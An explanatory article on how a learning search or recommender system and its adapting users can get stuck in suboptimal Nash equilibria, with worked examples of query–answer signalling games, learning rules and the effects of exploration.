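# How a learning system and its adapting users can settle on a suboptimal Nash equilibrium

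## The learning system and the user as two players

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash introduced the idea in 1950 and proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium. Many games have several, and the players' payoffs can differ considerably between them. An equilibrium is suboptimal if some other attainable outcome would give at least one player a higher payoff and neither player a lower one.

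A system that learns from its users can end up in a suboptimal equilibrium with them. The learning system, such as a search engine, recommender or database interface, uses an algorithm to update its behaviour from user feedback such as clicks. The user is a person, or software acting for one, who changes behaviour in response to the system. If detailed queries bring bad results at first and users stop typing them, the system gets no feedback that would help it learn to answer them. Both sides could then do better, even though each has adapted sensibly to the other.

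McCamish, Termehchy and Ghadakchi (2018) point out in *A Signaling Game Approach to Data Querying and Interaction* that query systems built to learn from feedback generally treat the user as fixed. They assume that, for any given need, the user picks queries from an unchanging probability distribution. If the user also learns, the system is estimating a distribution that changes, partly in response to the system's own answers.

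### Strategies, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a player is anything that chooses among actions and receives a payoff that depends on all players' choices. The learning system's payoff is the quantity its algorithm is designed to increase, such as the share of results that users mark as relevant, so calling the system a player doesn't imply that it has wishes.

A strategy is a rule, possibly random, that links what a player knows to what the player does. In a search setting, the user's strategy, U, gives the probability of each query for each need, and the system's strategy, D, gives the probability of each answer for each query. In each round, a need arises, the user types a query, the system answers, and both collect their payoffs. A single round is called the stage game. The repeated game is the stage game played over and over, with each side free to adjust its strategy between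 rounds.

Write v(U, D) for the user's expected payoff and w(U, D) for the system's. Then:

- D is a best response to U if w(U, D) ≥ w(U, D′) for every other system strategy D′. The user's best response to D has the same definition with v.
- (U, D) is a Nash equilibrium if each strategy is a best response to the other.
- (U, D) is a strict Nash equilibrium if both inequalities are strict, so that any change made alone costs the player who makes it.

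These conditions concern the stage game, and they describe somewhat short-sighted players. McCamish and colleagues note that some users may accept a loss now to earn more later, which a test based on one round's payoff does not account for. The conditions also assume that neither side commits to a strategy first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, by contrast, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) best-responds to it.

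Much depends on whether the incentives of the system and the user are aligned. They are aligned if both players receive the same payoff, or at least rank all outcomes in the same order. They are misaligned if the players rank some outcomes differently without being fully opposed. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) covers both cases with one formula. The system in the paper is an algorithmic adviser, such as one that suggests nightly prices to hosts on a rental platform. If the best price for the host is x and the host charges y, the host loses (y − x)² and the system loses (y − x − b)². When b is zero, the incentives are aligned. When b is above zero, the system does best if the host charges b more than the host's best price, though a price far from both x and x + b is bad for both players.

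When both players receive the same payoff, the best attainable outcome is always a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by leaving it. The only difficulty is reaching it. When the players' incentives are misaligned, this is no longer guaranteed, because either player may abandon an outcome that both prefer in order to raise its own payoff.

### Three universities and two queries

In a small example from McCamish and colleagues, a database holds the rankings of several universities abbreviated MSU. The user wants the ranking of Mississippi State, Michigan State or Missouri State, and these three intents are equally likely. The user knows only two queries, "MSU MI" and "MSU". Both sides get a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so their incentives are aligned. The expected payoff is the probability of a right answer, averaged over the three intents.

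In the poor equilibrium the user types "MSU" for everything.

| User's intent | Types "MSU MI" | Types "MSU" |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi State | 0 | 1 |
| Michigan State | 0 | 1 |
| Missouri State | 0 | 1 |

The system returns Michigan State whatever it receives.

| Query received | Returns Mississippi State | Returns Michigan State | Returns Missouri State |
|---|---|---|---|
| "MSU MI" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
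| "MSU" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the Michigan intent succeeds, so both sides earn 1/3. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither side can raise its payoff by changing its strategy alone. The system returns Michigan State for both queries, so the user gains nothing by switching queries. The user types "MSU" for all three intents equally often, so any answer to it is right one time in three, and the system's reply to "MSU MI" has no effect because the user never types it.

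In the better equilibrium the user reserves "MSU MI" for Michigan State.

| User's intent | Types "MSU MI" | Types "MSU" |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi State | 0 | 1 |
| Michigan State | 1 | 0 |
| Missouri State | 0 | 1 |

The system answers "MSU MI" with Michigan State and divides its answers to "MSU" between the other two.

| Query received | Returns Mississippi State | Returns Michigan State | Returns Missouri State |
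|---|---|---|---|
| "MSU MI" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "MSU" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Michigan intent now always succeeds and the other two succeed half the time, for an average of (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 2/3. A user who switched queries would never get the right university, because "MSU MI" returns only Michigan State and "MSU" returns only the other two. The system would lower the average by answering "MSU MI" with anything but Michigan State, or by ever returning Michigan State for "MSU". Shifting its answers to "MSU" from one remaining university to the other would leave the average unchanged.

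No pair of strategies has a payoff above 2/3. For each query, the system divides one unit of probability among the answers, so with two queries the three intents' probabilities of being satisfied add up to at most 2. Some pooling, meaning the use of one signal for several meanings, is therefore unavoidable. The poor equilibrium does worse than it needs to because it pools all three intents on one query and leaves the other unused.

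Neither equilibrium is strict, so a player can move away from the poor one without lowering the payoff. McCamish and colleagues conclude that the two sides have no incentive to leave it and will likely stay. The lack of incentive follows from the definition of a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't quite follow that they will likely stay. Suppose the user begins, for no particular reason, to type "MSU MI" for Michigan State. The payoff remains 1/3, but "MSU" now carries only the Mississippi and Missouri intents, and the system can double the payoff by returning either of those. Leaving the equilibrium this way takes a change by each player, and the first brings no gain. Whether it happens depends on how the players learn, and in particular on whether they ever try things without a reason. In a strict equilibrium, which can also be suboptimal, any change by one player alone would lower that player's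 payoff.

### How the players learn

Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they yield, while exploitation means choosing the action that does look best. A player who only exploits may never find a better action, because the estimate for an action improves only when somebody tries it. Learning rules differ mainly in where their exploration comes from.

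**Q-learning** is a method of keeping estimates. For each situation s and action a it stores a number Q(s, a), the payoff to expect from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. When rounds do not affect one another, the update after a payoff u is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α u,

where α, the learning rate, sets the weight of the newest result. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 0.50 becomes 0.55 after a payoff of 1. As Calvano and colleagues stress, the update does not determine which action to take. Q-learning has no exploration of its own and borrows it from a separate choice rule, commonly epsilon-greedy or softmax.

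**Epsilon-greedy** choice takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. The random choice ignores the estimates, so with three possible answers and ε = 0.1, each of the two answers with lower estimates appears about 3% of the time, whether its estimate is close to the highest or far below it. Designers often reduce ε as learning proceeds.

**Softmax** choice selects action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q(s, a) is the action's estimated value and τ is the temperature. A high temperature makes all actions nearly equally likely, and a temperature close to zero makes the action with the highest estimate nearly certain. According to *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of the AI textbook at artint.info, an action whose estimate is two points lower than another's is chosen about 14% as often at a temperature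 of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it is chosen less than 2% as often. Lowering the temperature over time therefore produces much exploration early and little later, and the schedule determines how much the player explores before it stops. Calvano and colleagues combine softmax with a small share of messages chosen uniformly at random, so every message always has some chance of being sent.

**UCB**, short for upper confidence bound, explores without any randomness. It adds to each action's average payoff a bonus for having been tried seldom, and takes the action with the highest total. In the version that McCamish and colleagues use for search, the score of an answer to a given query is

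W/X + α √(2 ln t / X),

where X counts the times the system has shown the answer, W the times users selected it, and t the times the query has come in; α here scales the bonus. Take α = 1 and t = 100. An answer shown 90 times and selected 45 times scores 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82. One shown 10 times and selected twice scores 0.20 + 0.96 = 1.16, so the system shows the weaker answer next. The bonus shrinks with every trial, and the method rests on the assumption that an answer's true success rate stays put. A user who changes the meaning of a query breaks that assumption.

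**Roth–Erev learning** chooses each action with probability proportional to the total reward it has earned so far. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, describe it with urns. Applied to the database, the system has an urn for each query, with balls in one colour for each answer. It draws a ball, gives the answer of that colour and puts the ball back; if the answer was right, it adds another of the same colour. The user does the same with an urn for each intent and a colour for each query. Exploration comes from the balls the urns start with. An urn that starts with one ball in each of three colours gives every answer a 1/3 chance. After seven successes for Michigan State, it holds ten balls, eight of them for Michigan State, and each other answer has a 1/10 chance. Failure removes no balls, so no action's probability ever reaches zero, but early luck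 strongly affects the proportions and later evidence changes them less and less.

Either side can follow any of these rules. McCamish and colleagues use Roth–Erev learning for both the user and the system. Calvano and colleagues use a learning algorithm only for the system, and the user immediately best-responds to the system's current strategy. This is a fair approximation when people work out the system's behavior faster than the system updates it.

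### Convergence, equilibrium and quality

Whether learning settles down at all, whether it settles on an equilibrium, and whether that equilibrium is any good are three separate questions. An old defence of the Nash equilibrium, that "the players will eventually get there", conflates them.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proved that there are games in which no learning process of a very general kind converges to the Nash equilibria. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) narrows that result. The 2022 proof relies on a demanding definition of convergence and on a degenerate game, one with unusually many ties between best responses. In games without such ties, some processes always reach an equilibrium. The simplest picks an equilibrium and moves directly toward it, but computing even one step is as hard as finding the equilibrium.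 No known rule with easily computed steps reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point, and Biggar and colleagues conjecture that none exists, barring a major surprise in complexity theory.

Most results showing that players settle on an equilibrium cover special classes of games, such as potential games, in which a single function tracks what any player gains by changing strategy alone. Games where both sides receive the same payoff are potential games, with the shared payoff as the function, so the prospects for settling are better when incentives are aligned. With misaligned incentives, the adviser studied by Calvano and colleagues never settles, but in their simulations its endless cycling leaves both sides better off than the best equilibrium would.

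Play can also settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. For example, a system that never explores may keep showing an answer that earns 0.4 and never show another that would earn 0.9, because its initial estimate for the second answer was zero. Its behaviour has stopped changing, but it could earn more by switching answers even if users changed nothing. Permanent exploration causes a smaller departure from equilibrium. A softmax player whose temperature stays above zero sometimes takes inferior actions, so it settles near a Nash equilibrium at best and rarely exactly on one.

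An equilibrium's stability is a poor guide to its quality. *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning*, a survey by Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), reports that under a broad family of learning rules, every strict Nash equilibrium of a finite game attracts play that starts close enough to it. An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse, regardless of how high the equilibrium payoff is. Hu and colleagues studied a game much like the database example, in which two Roth–Erev learners share one payoff. Their expected payoff tends to rise from round to round and converges with probability one. The players can still settle on a language with needless synonyms and overloaded signals, and in one example they end up with 80% of the payoff they could have earned.

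## Theory: how two sides with the same goal get stuck

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but they might both gain by changing together, so a shared payoff does not guarantee the best outcome. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) gives a small example in which two agents each move left or right, and both earn 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 otherwise. If each tosses a fair coin to decide, they meet half the time. Neither can do better alone, because left and right do equally well against a coin-tosser, so the pair is in equilibrium at half the payoff it could have.

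Two learners would easily leave this equilibrium. Once one agent starts going left slightly more often, the other does best by going left every time, and the first then gains by following. Other suboptimal equilibria are harder to leave, either because the first side to depart gets a lower payoff or because a small departure gives the other side no reason to respond.

Players who knew every payoff in advance could avoid some of these difficulties. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, points out that when one outcome is better for both players than any other, each can find an equilibrium by looking for its own highest payoff. But neither a user nor a search system knows all the payoffs. There are also usually several best outcomes, because the payoff stays the same if two queries swap meanings for both the user and the system. Two players who both aim for the highest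 payoff may therefore aim for different outcomes.

### An equilibrium that costs nothing to leave

In the university example, the user can leave the poor equilibrium without lowering the payoff by moving one intent to the unused query, "MSU MI". The system can then double the payoff. Even if the user sends only 1% of the searches for Mississippi State through "MSU MI", they are the only searches on that query, so the system's best reply to it is Mississippi State. Once the system gives that reply, the user gains by sending the rest through "MSU MI" too.

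### A strict equilibrium: 4.1 against 5

McCamish and colleagues also construct a suboptimal equilibrium in which either side would lower its reward by changing its strategy alone. Their example has three intents (e1, e2, e3), three possible answers (s1, s2, s3) and two queries (q1, q2). Both sides receive the same reward, which depends on the intent and the answer.

| Intent | Reward for s1 | Reward for s2 | Reward for s3 |
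|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e2 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| e3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With two queries and fixed replies, the system can give at most two different answers, so one intent will not get its best answer. The two arrangements below differ in which intent that is.

| Intent | Worse arrangement | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | types q2, gets s1, earns 1 | types q2, gets s2, earns 0 |
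| e2 | types q1, gets s3, earns 0.1 | types q2, gets s2, earns 2 |
| e3 | types q1, gets s3, earns 3 | types q1, gets s3, earns 3 |
| Total | 4.1 | 5 |

If the three intents are equally likely, the expected payoff per round is a third of each total, or about 1.37 and 1.67. No other arrangement has a total above 5.

The worse arrangement is a strict equilibrium. The user would lose 1 by moving e1 to q1, 0.1 by moving e2 to q2, and 3 by moving e3 to q2. If the system answered q1 with s2, the ideal reply for e2, it would earn 2 on that query instead of 3.1. It would lose 1 by answering q2 with anything other than s1, because e1 is the only intent behind q2.

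There are two ways to get from 4.1 to 5, and both begin with a loss:

- If the user moves first, by typing q2 for e2, the total falls to 4.0. The system can then answer q2 with s2, which raises it to 5.
- If the system moves first, by answering q2 with s2, the total falls to 3.1. The user can then move e2 to q2, which again raises it to 5.

The user's loss of 0.1 is small, but the user also has to persist. Answering q2 with s1 yields 1 from e1, while answering with s2 yields 2 times the share of e2 searches that use q2. The system therefore gains by switching to s2 only when that share exceeds one half. A user who only occasionally tries q2 for e2 loses a little each time and gives the system no reason to switch. In the university example, by contrast, the smallest departure was enough to give the system a reason to change.

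McCamish and colleagues call both arrangements strict equilibria, and so does the journal version by McCamish, Ghadakchi and colleagues, *A Game-theoretic Approach to Data Interaction*. The better arrangement is an equilibrium but not a strict one, because e1 earns 0 with either query and the user can move it from q2 to q1 without lowering the payoff. This breaks the papers' own condition that every intent has a single best query in a strict equilibrium. The error matters little. Whichever query the user chooses for e1, s2 remains the best reply to q2 and s3 the best reply to q1, so the total stays at 5. The worse arrangement is strict, which is all the papers need to conclude that players are unlikely to move from 4.1 to 5.

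McCamish and colleagues prove that in any strict equilibrium the user types every available query for some intent, and the system never gives two queries the same answer. Otherwise, the system could change its reply to an unused query, or the user could switch between two queries with the same reply, without lowering the payoff. So if there are as many queries as intents, each intent has its own query and the system's best reply is the ideal answer. A strict equilibrium can be suboptimal only when there are fewer queries than intents, as when a user knows few ways to phrase a request. Some answers then never appear, whatever the user types. In the worse arrangement, the missing answer is s2, the ideal answer for e2.

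The example also depends on s3 being slightly useful for e2, because the reward of 0.1 keeps the user from moving e2 to q2. If that reward were 0, the user could move e2 without losing any reward, and the equilibrium would be as easy to leave as the one in the university example. When answers are simply right or wrong, an intent whose answer never appears earns 0 with every query, so the user loses nothing by switching queries. Search results are often partly useful, so the strict case can arise in practice.

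### Wrong beliefs that nothing tests

A learner has data only on the actions it has tried, whereas the comparisons above assume that each player knows what its other actions would earn. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced self-confirming equilibrium for learners in this position in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player best-responds to its beliefs about the other, and those beliefs agree with everything the player observes, but they may be wrong about how the other would respond to actions that nobody takes. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, since correct beliefs support it, but some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

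A change to the university example shows the difference. The user still types "MSU" for everything, and the system still answers Michigan State. This time, the system would return Missouri State for "MSU MI", but the user believes that query is useless, perhaps because it brought a bad result before the system had learned anything. The user could raise the payoff from 1/3 to 2/3 by typing "MSU MI" for Missouri State, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. However, the user sees only the replies to "MSU", which don't contradict the belief. The queries, answers and payoffs are the same as in the original 1/3 equilibrium, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from a log of the searches.

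The system can be wrong in the same way. McCamish and colleagues describe query interfaces that rank possible interpretations with a fixed scoring function and show only the top few. Users can give feedback only on what they see, so what the system learns stays biased towards its initial ranking. It may never discover that users want a low-scoring interpretation. Each side's errors can also keep the other's from being corrected. For example, if users give up on detailed queries, the system never learns to answer them.

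False beliefs and strict equilibria need different remedies. In the altered university example, searching once for Missouri State with "MSU MI" would show the user that the belief was wrong. In the 4.1 equilibrium, the user correctly believes that typing q2 for e2 earns less as long as the system keeps its present replies, so trying it once would only confirm the belief.

An outside observer would struggle to tell which situation a real system is in. McCamish and colleagues note in the journal version that an observer might be able to inspect the system's strategy but cannot know the user's for certain. Even an observer who knew that the two sides were in equilibrium would have trouble deciding whether to encourage them to persist with changes that bring no immediate reward. Those changes could lead to a better equilibrium, but they would be a waste if the two sides had already found the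 best one.

### What the convergence theorems prove

Equilibrium analysis shows where players could get stuck, but finding where they actually end up requires following a learning rule over time. McCamish and colleagues do this for Roth–Erev learning and prove that the expected payoff tends to rise and converges with probability one.

The proof also shows why the payoff can stop rising too early. When the user updates, the expected payoff increases on average by

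Σᵢ πᵢ² Vᵢ / (Sᵢ + 1).

Here πᵢ is the probability of intent i, and Sᵢ is the total weight in the user's urn for that intent. Vᵢ is the variance of the success rate across the user's queries for intent i, weighted by how often the user types each one. A variance is never negative, so the expected payoff never falls on average. It is also bounded above, so it must converge.

However, the variance is zero whenever all the queries that the user types for an intent succeed equally often, even if they all rarely succeed. It is also zero if the user types only one query for the intent. The formula compares only the queries in use, so it does not measure what the two sides could achieve if both changed. In the 1/3 equilibrium every Vᵢ is zero, so the average improvement is also zero.

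If the user's strategy is fixed, the theorem holds for any scale of rewards. If the user adapts too, the proof assumes that answers are either right or wrong, and that the user and the system update in different rounds. The example in 4.1 has graded rewards, so the proof doesn't cover it when the user adapts. McCamish and colleagues leave open which equilibrium the two learners reach. Convergence is still useful because, as they point out, some well-known learning methods cycle without settling even when both players share a payoff.

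A much stronger result holds for the smallest possible language, which has two states and two signals, corresponding to two intents and two queries. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) assumes that the states are equally likely, both players follow Roth–Erev learning, and each urn starts with one ball of each colour. It proves that the success rate then approaches 100% with probability one. The players end up with one of the two perfect codes, each with probability 1/2. Other starting contents change these odds, but the success rate still approaches 100% as long as every colour is present.

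The game has bad equilibria, in which the sender chooses signals without regard to the state, the receiver ignores them, and the players succeed half the time. The theorem holds because these equilibria are unstable. Suppose, for example, that the first success comes when the sender uses signal A for state 1. Each player adds a ball, so the sender now picks A for state 1 with probability 2/3, and the receiver reads A as state 1 with probability 2/3. For state 2, signal A now works only a third of the time, while B still works half the time. Successes for state 2 will therefore tend to come from B and reinforce its use for that state. The overall success rate has already risen from 50% to about 51%, and further successes tend to make the signals' meanings more distinct.

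This argument relies on the states being equally likely, because then any slight association between a signal and a state is enough to change the best reply. Suppose instead that state 1 occurs 90% of the time and the receiver always assumes it. Both players then earn 0.9. If the sender uses A and B equally often for state 1, then B stands for state 1 in 45% of all rounds. Even if the sender always used B for state 2, B would stand for state 2 in only 10% of rounds, so the receiver would still do best to read B as state 1. To change that, the sender would have to use B in less than a ninth of state 1 rounds.

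Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, reports the same tendency in larger games, where basic urn learning is much more likely to pool a rare state with others. A separate signal for a rare state adds little to the expected payoff, so the pressure to develop one is weak. For search, this suggests that unusual requests are most at risk of never getting their own query.

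### Synonyms and shared signals in larger languages

With three or more intents, two Roth–Erev learners can get stuck even if all intents are equally likely and there are enough queries for all of them. The table gives an example with three intents and three queries.

| Intent | User types | System returns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 or 2, equally often | 1/2 |
| 2 | A | 1 or 2, equally often | 1/2 |
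| 3 | B or C, equally often | 3 | 1 |

The average success rate is 2/3, although a perfect code would reach 1. Intents 1 and 2 share a query, while intent 3 has two, one more than it needs. Neither side can improve the result by changing alone. If the user types C for intent 2, the system still interprets it as intent 3, and if the system interprets C as intent 2, the user still types it only for intent 3. To escape, the user has to stop typing C for intent 3 and the system then has to start interpreting C as intent 2, but the success rate rises only once the user starts typing C for intent 2.

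Hu and colleagues prove that learners can end up in arrangements of this kind. Each intent is linked to the queries that the user types for it, and linked intents and queries form a group. The table has two groups: intents 1 and 2 with query A, and intent 3 with queries B and C. Two Roth–Erev learners converge with positive probability to each arrangement in which every intent and every query belongs to a group and each group contains either a single intent or a single query. The average success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of intents, which is 2/3 in the table. Five intents and five queries in four groups give the 80% mentioned earlier.

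These learners can get stuck permanently even though Roth–Erev learning never reduces any action's probability to zero, because a new meaning takes hold only if both players try it in the same round. Suppose that one ball in 1,000 in the user's urn for intent 2 stands for query C, and one in 1,000 in the system's urn for C stands for answer 2. When intent 2 comes up, this combination has about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. As both urns fill with other balls, the chance shrinks roughly as one over the square of the number of rounds. Chances that shrink this fast have a finite sum over all future rounds, so there is a positive probability that the combination never succeeds again.

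Evolutionary game theory reaches much the same conclusion by another route. Its standard model, the replicator dynamics, describes a population in which a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to the gap between its payoff and the average payoff. Christina Pawlowitsch showed that these dynamics can stop at suboptimal languages. Her analysis uses neutral stability, which means that a small group with a different strategy can do as well as the rest of the population but never better. As Hu and colleagues restate her result, an equilibrium is neutrally stable if it meets two conditions:

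- Either every signal is in use, or every answer occurs in reply to some signal.
- If several states share a signal, each of them uses only that signal, and if several signals share an answer, each of them always gets that answer.

The language in the table meets both conditions. The agreement with the learning results is expected, because two Roth–Erev learners change, on average, according to a replicator-type equation. Hu and colleagues prove that, among languages that use every signal and every answer, the stable points of the learning process are exactly the neutrally stable languages.

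The 1/3 equilibrium in the university example fails the first condition because the user never types "MSU MI" and the system never returns Mississippi State or Missouri State. With three intents and two queries, every arrangement covered by the theorem of Hu and colleagues has two groups and earns the maximum of 2/3. So the university example shows that a poor equilibrium exists, but these results give no reason to expect two such learners to settle there. The three-by-three language is better evidence that learners with a shared goal can get stuck.

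The theorem shows only that the probability of this outcome is positive. It gives no figures, and the probability may be very small. Faster learning does not necessarily help either. *Stability and evolution of synonyms and homonyms in signaling game* (2022), which studies populations whose members both speak and listen, reports that a parameter setting that speeds up convergence does not necessarily lead to a perfect code.

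### Which assumptions rule out the trap

In 1993, Karl Wärneryd reached the more favourable conclusion that evolution can always lead to a perfect code in signalling games with common interests. His result differs because he assumed that players use only pure strategies, meaning that the sender always uses the same signal for a given state and the receiver always gives the same answer to a given signal.

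Suppose there are at least as many signals as states. If two states share a signal and no state uses more than one, at least one signal is unused. The receiver can change its response to that signal, without lowering the payoff, to suit a state for which communication currently fails. The sender then gains by using the signal for that state. The same steps work from any code in which states share signals and each state uses only one, so the players can leave any suboptimal equilibrium of this kind without ever lowering the payoff. In the three-by-three language, a mixed strategy blocks these steps. The user sometimes types B and sometimes C for intent 3, so neither query is free for another intent.

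Search systems seldom satisfy the favourable assumption. Even if every individual always types the same query for intent 3, some people may type B and others C. A system that learns from their combined feedback then receives a mixture of both queries, which favours keeping both replies. The assumption that there are enough signals can also fail. In the 4.1 equilibrium both players use pure strategies, but two queries have to serve three intents, so no query is left over.

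A different learning rule can also remove the trap. Shearer traces the problem to the separate urns that a Roth–Erev sender keeps for each state. When the sender draws from the urn for state 2, it ignores how strongly a signal is already tied to state 1, so it can end up using the same signal for both states. In Shearer's alternative, each signal has an urn of balls that stand for states. The sender goes through the signals in a fixed order, draws a ball from each one's urn and sends the first signal whose ball matches the current state. If none matches, it sends nothing. Once a signal's urn is full of balls for state 1, the sender will rarely draw a match from it in state 2 and will move on to another signal. The receiver chooses among its actions in the same way.

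Shearer proves that two players who follow this rule reach a perfect code with probability one whenever there are as many signals as states. The result holds for any nonzero state probabilities and any starting contents that include every ball type. One set of simulations had five states, the rarest of which came up about 1.3% of the time. After 10 million rounds, 99.1% of the 10,000 runs had a success rate above 99.9%.

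So a shared goal can be enough if both sides learn in the right way. But the theorem is hard to apply in practice because it requires both the sender and the receiver to follow the rule. The designer of a search system can choose how the system learns but not how its users learn, and no single user will type 10 million queries.

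## Theory: what exploration can and cannot repair

A designer can also choose how much the system explores and on which queries. Exploration is the usual remedy for a system that has settled on poor answers. Sometimes it works, sometimes it makes no difference, and sometimes it moves the players from a good equilibrium to a bad one.

### Stopping too early

Even a learner that explores optimally can settle on the worse of two actions. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who does not know how customers will respond to different prices. The seller may follow the best possible policy and still never learn which price is better.

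The same thing can happen in search. Suppose a system has an old answer that satisfies 60% of users and a new answer that is equally likely to satisfy 80% or 20%. A success in the next round is worth 90% as much as a success now. The new answer's expected success rate is only 50%, but the optimal policy still begins by showing it, because the system can keep it if it does well and drop it if it doesn't. Each success multiplies the odds that the new answer is the good one by four, and each failure divides them by four. The optimal policy returns to the old answer as soon as failures outnumber successes, when the new answer's expected success rate has fallen to 32%.

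Even if the new answer is the good one, failures will outnumber successes at some point with probability 0.2/0.8, or one in four. The system then keeps the old answer permanently. A more patient system that waited until failures led by three would wrongly drop the good answer only one time in 64. But as long as later rounds count for less than earlier ones, a long enough run of failures will end the testing.

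The *Gittins index* of an untested action is the lowest success rate a known action can have for a lone learner to do best by never testing the other. *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (Brânzei and Peres, 2019) notes that this index is higher than the untested action's expected success rate. An optimal learner therefore accepts some immediate loss to gain information, but only up to a limit. A system that showed a random answer in a fixed share of rounds would eventually identify the better answer, but it would also keep showing worse ones.

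Stopping exploration early does more harm when users adapt, because an answer can become useful after the system has stopped testing it. *A Signaling Game Approach to Databases Querying and Interaction* (2016), a version of the paper by McCamish and colleagues, describes a user who has typed two queries for the same intent, so the system has learned to give both the same answer. If the user later tries one of those queries for a second intent, a system that commits early is unlikely to return the right answer, and the user has little reason to persist.

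### Exploring on the right query

In the 4.1 equilibrium, the user types q1 for e2 and earns 0.1. Typing q2 instead would earn nothing, although it would earn 2 if the system answered q2 with s2.

Suppose the system tries s2 in a share x of the searches on q2 and explores nowhere else. The user then earns 2x by typing q2 for e2. If x exceeds 5%, this is more than 0.1, so the user gains by moving e2 to q2. Once more than half of the e2 searches use q2, the system gains by switching to s2 completely. With x at 10%, the total first falls from 4.1 to 4.0, returns to 4.1 when the user moves, and rises to 5 when the system switches.

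The user has to explore too, because otherwise the system tries s2 only on people who want s1. Even then, if the system shows s2 in 10% of searches on q2, a user who wants e2 and tries q2 ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing s2.

Exploring equally on both queries does not give the user a reason to switch from q1 to q2. A random answer earns (0 + 2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.7 on average for e2, whichever query the user types. If the system answers randomly in a share ε of searches, e2 earns 0.1(1 − ε) + 0.7ε with q1 and 0.7ε with q2. The difference, 0.1(1 − ε), favors q1 unless the system's answers are completely random.

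Softmax exploration widens the gap because it tries an answer more often when the estimated loss is small. On q1, where half the searches are for e2, the average reward per search is 1 for s2 and 1.55 for s3, so showing s2 loses 0.55. On q2, the reward is 0 for s2 and 1 for s1, so showing s2 loses 1. The system therefore tries s2 mainly on q1, the query that the user already types for e2.

| How the system explores | Reward for e2 with q1 | Reward for e2 with q2 |
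|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.10 | 0 |
| s2 in 10% of searches on q2 only | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Random answers in 30% of searches on both queries | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Softmax on both queries, temperature 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

A designer who does not know which query matters could explore on one query at a time, long enough for users to notice. This would be slow with thousands of queries, but in this example it would carry little risk of undoing the better arrangement. If the system reached that arrangement and then explored on q2 alone, e2 would move back to q1 only if s2 appeared in less than 5% of searches on q2.

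### When exploration favours the worse outcome

In other games, the better equilibrium is the fragile one. In a *stag hunt*, two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. In search, hunting stag might correspond to the user writing full questions and the system trying to interpret them, while hunting hare corresponds to using keywords. Both players do best when they hunt stag together, but their incentives are not fully aligned, because if they choose differently, each would rather be the one hunting hare.

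The game has two strict equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Hunting stag has a higher expected payoff than hunting hare only if the partner hunts stag more than 3/4 of the time.

Random exploration by one player can draw the other away from joint stag but never towards it. Suppose the partner chooses between stag and hare by coin toss in a share ε of rounds. If the partner otherwise hunts hare, the probability of stag is ε/2. Even with constant exploration this is only 1/2, below the 3/4 needed to make stag worthwhile. If the partner otherwise hunts stag, the probability of stag is 1 − ε/2, which falls below 3/4 when ε exceeds 1/2.

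This is an example of *relative overgeneralisation*. As *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) defines it, players prefer a suboptimal equilibrium to an optimal one because their actions in the suboptimal equilibrium do better against arbitrary actions by the partner.

Players with identical payoffs can have the same problem. In an example from *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two players choose among A, B and C. Both get 3 if they both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If the partner chooses A with probability p, then A earns 3p − 6(1 − p) and either other action earns −6p, so A is better only if p exceeds 2/5. Players who begin by choosing at random choose A a third of the time, so both learn to avoid it. If A and B were the only actions, random play would raise p to 1/2 and both would learn to choose A. Adding actions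 therefore makes the problem worse, and a search system may have thousands of possible answers.

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies how Q-learners with a shared payoff explore and which equilibrium they reach. It proposes optimistic exploration, which makes the best equilibrium more likely. An optimistic learner gives extra weight to the best result an action has brought, so it keeps trying A despite the losses when its partner chooses something else. When payoffs are partly random, however, that best result may have been luck.

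Another approach is to reward players for reaching combinations of situations they have rarely reached together. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests this with two agents that each move along a line, and finds that it helps them discover the best combination of positions. A search system would struggle to use this approach because it cannot see the user's intent or decide which query the user types.

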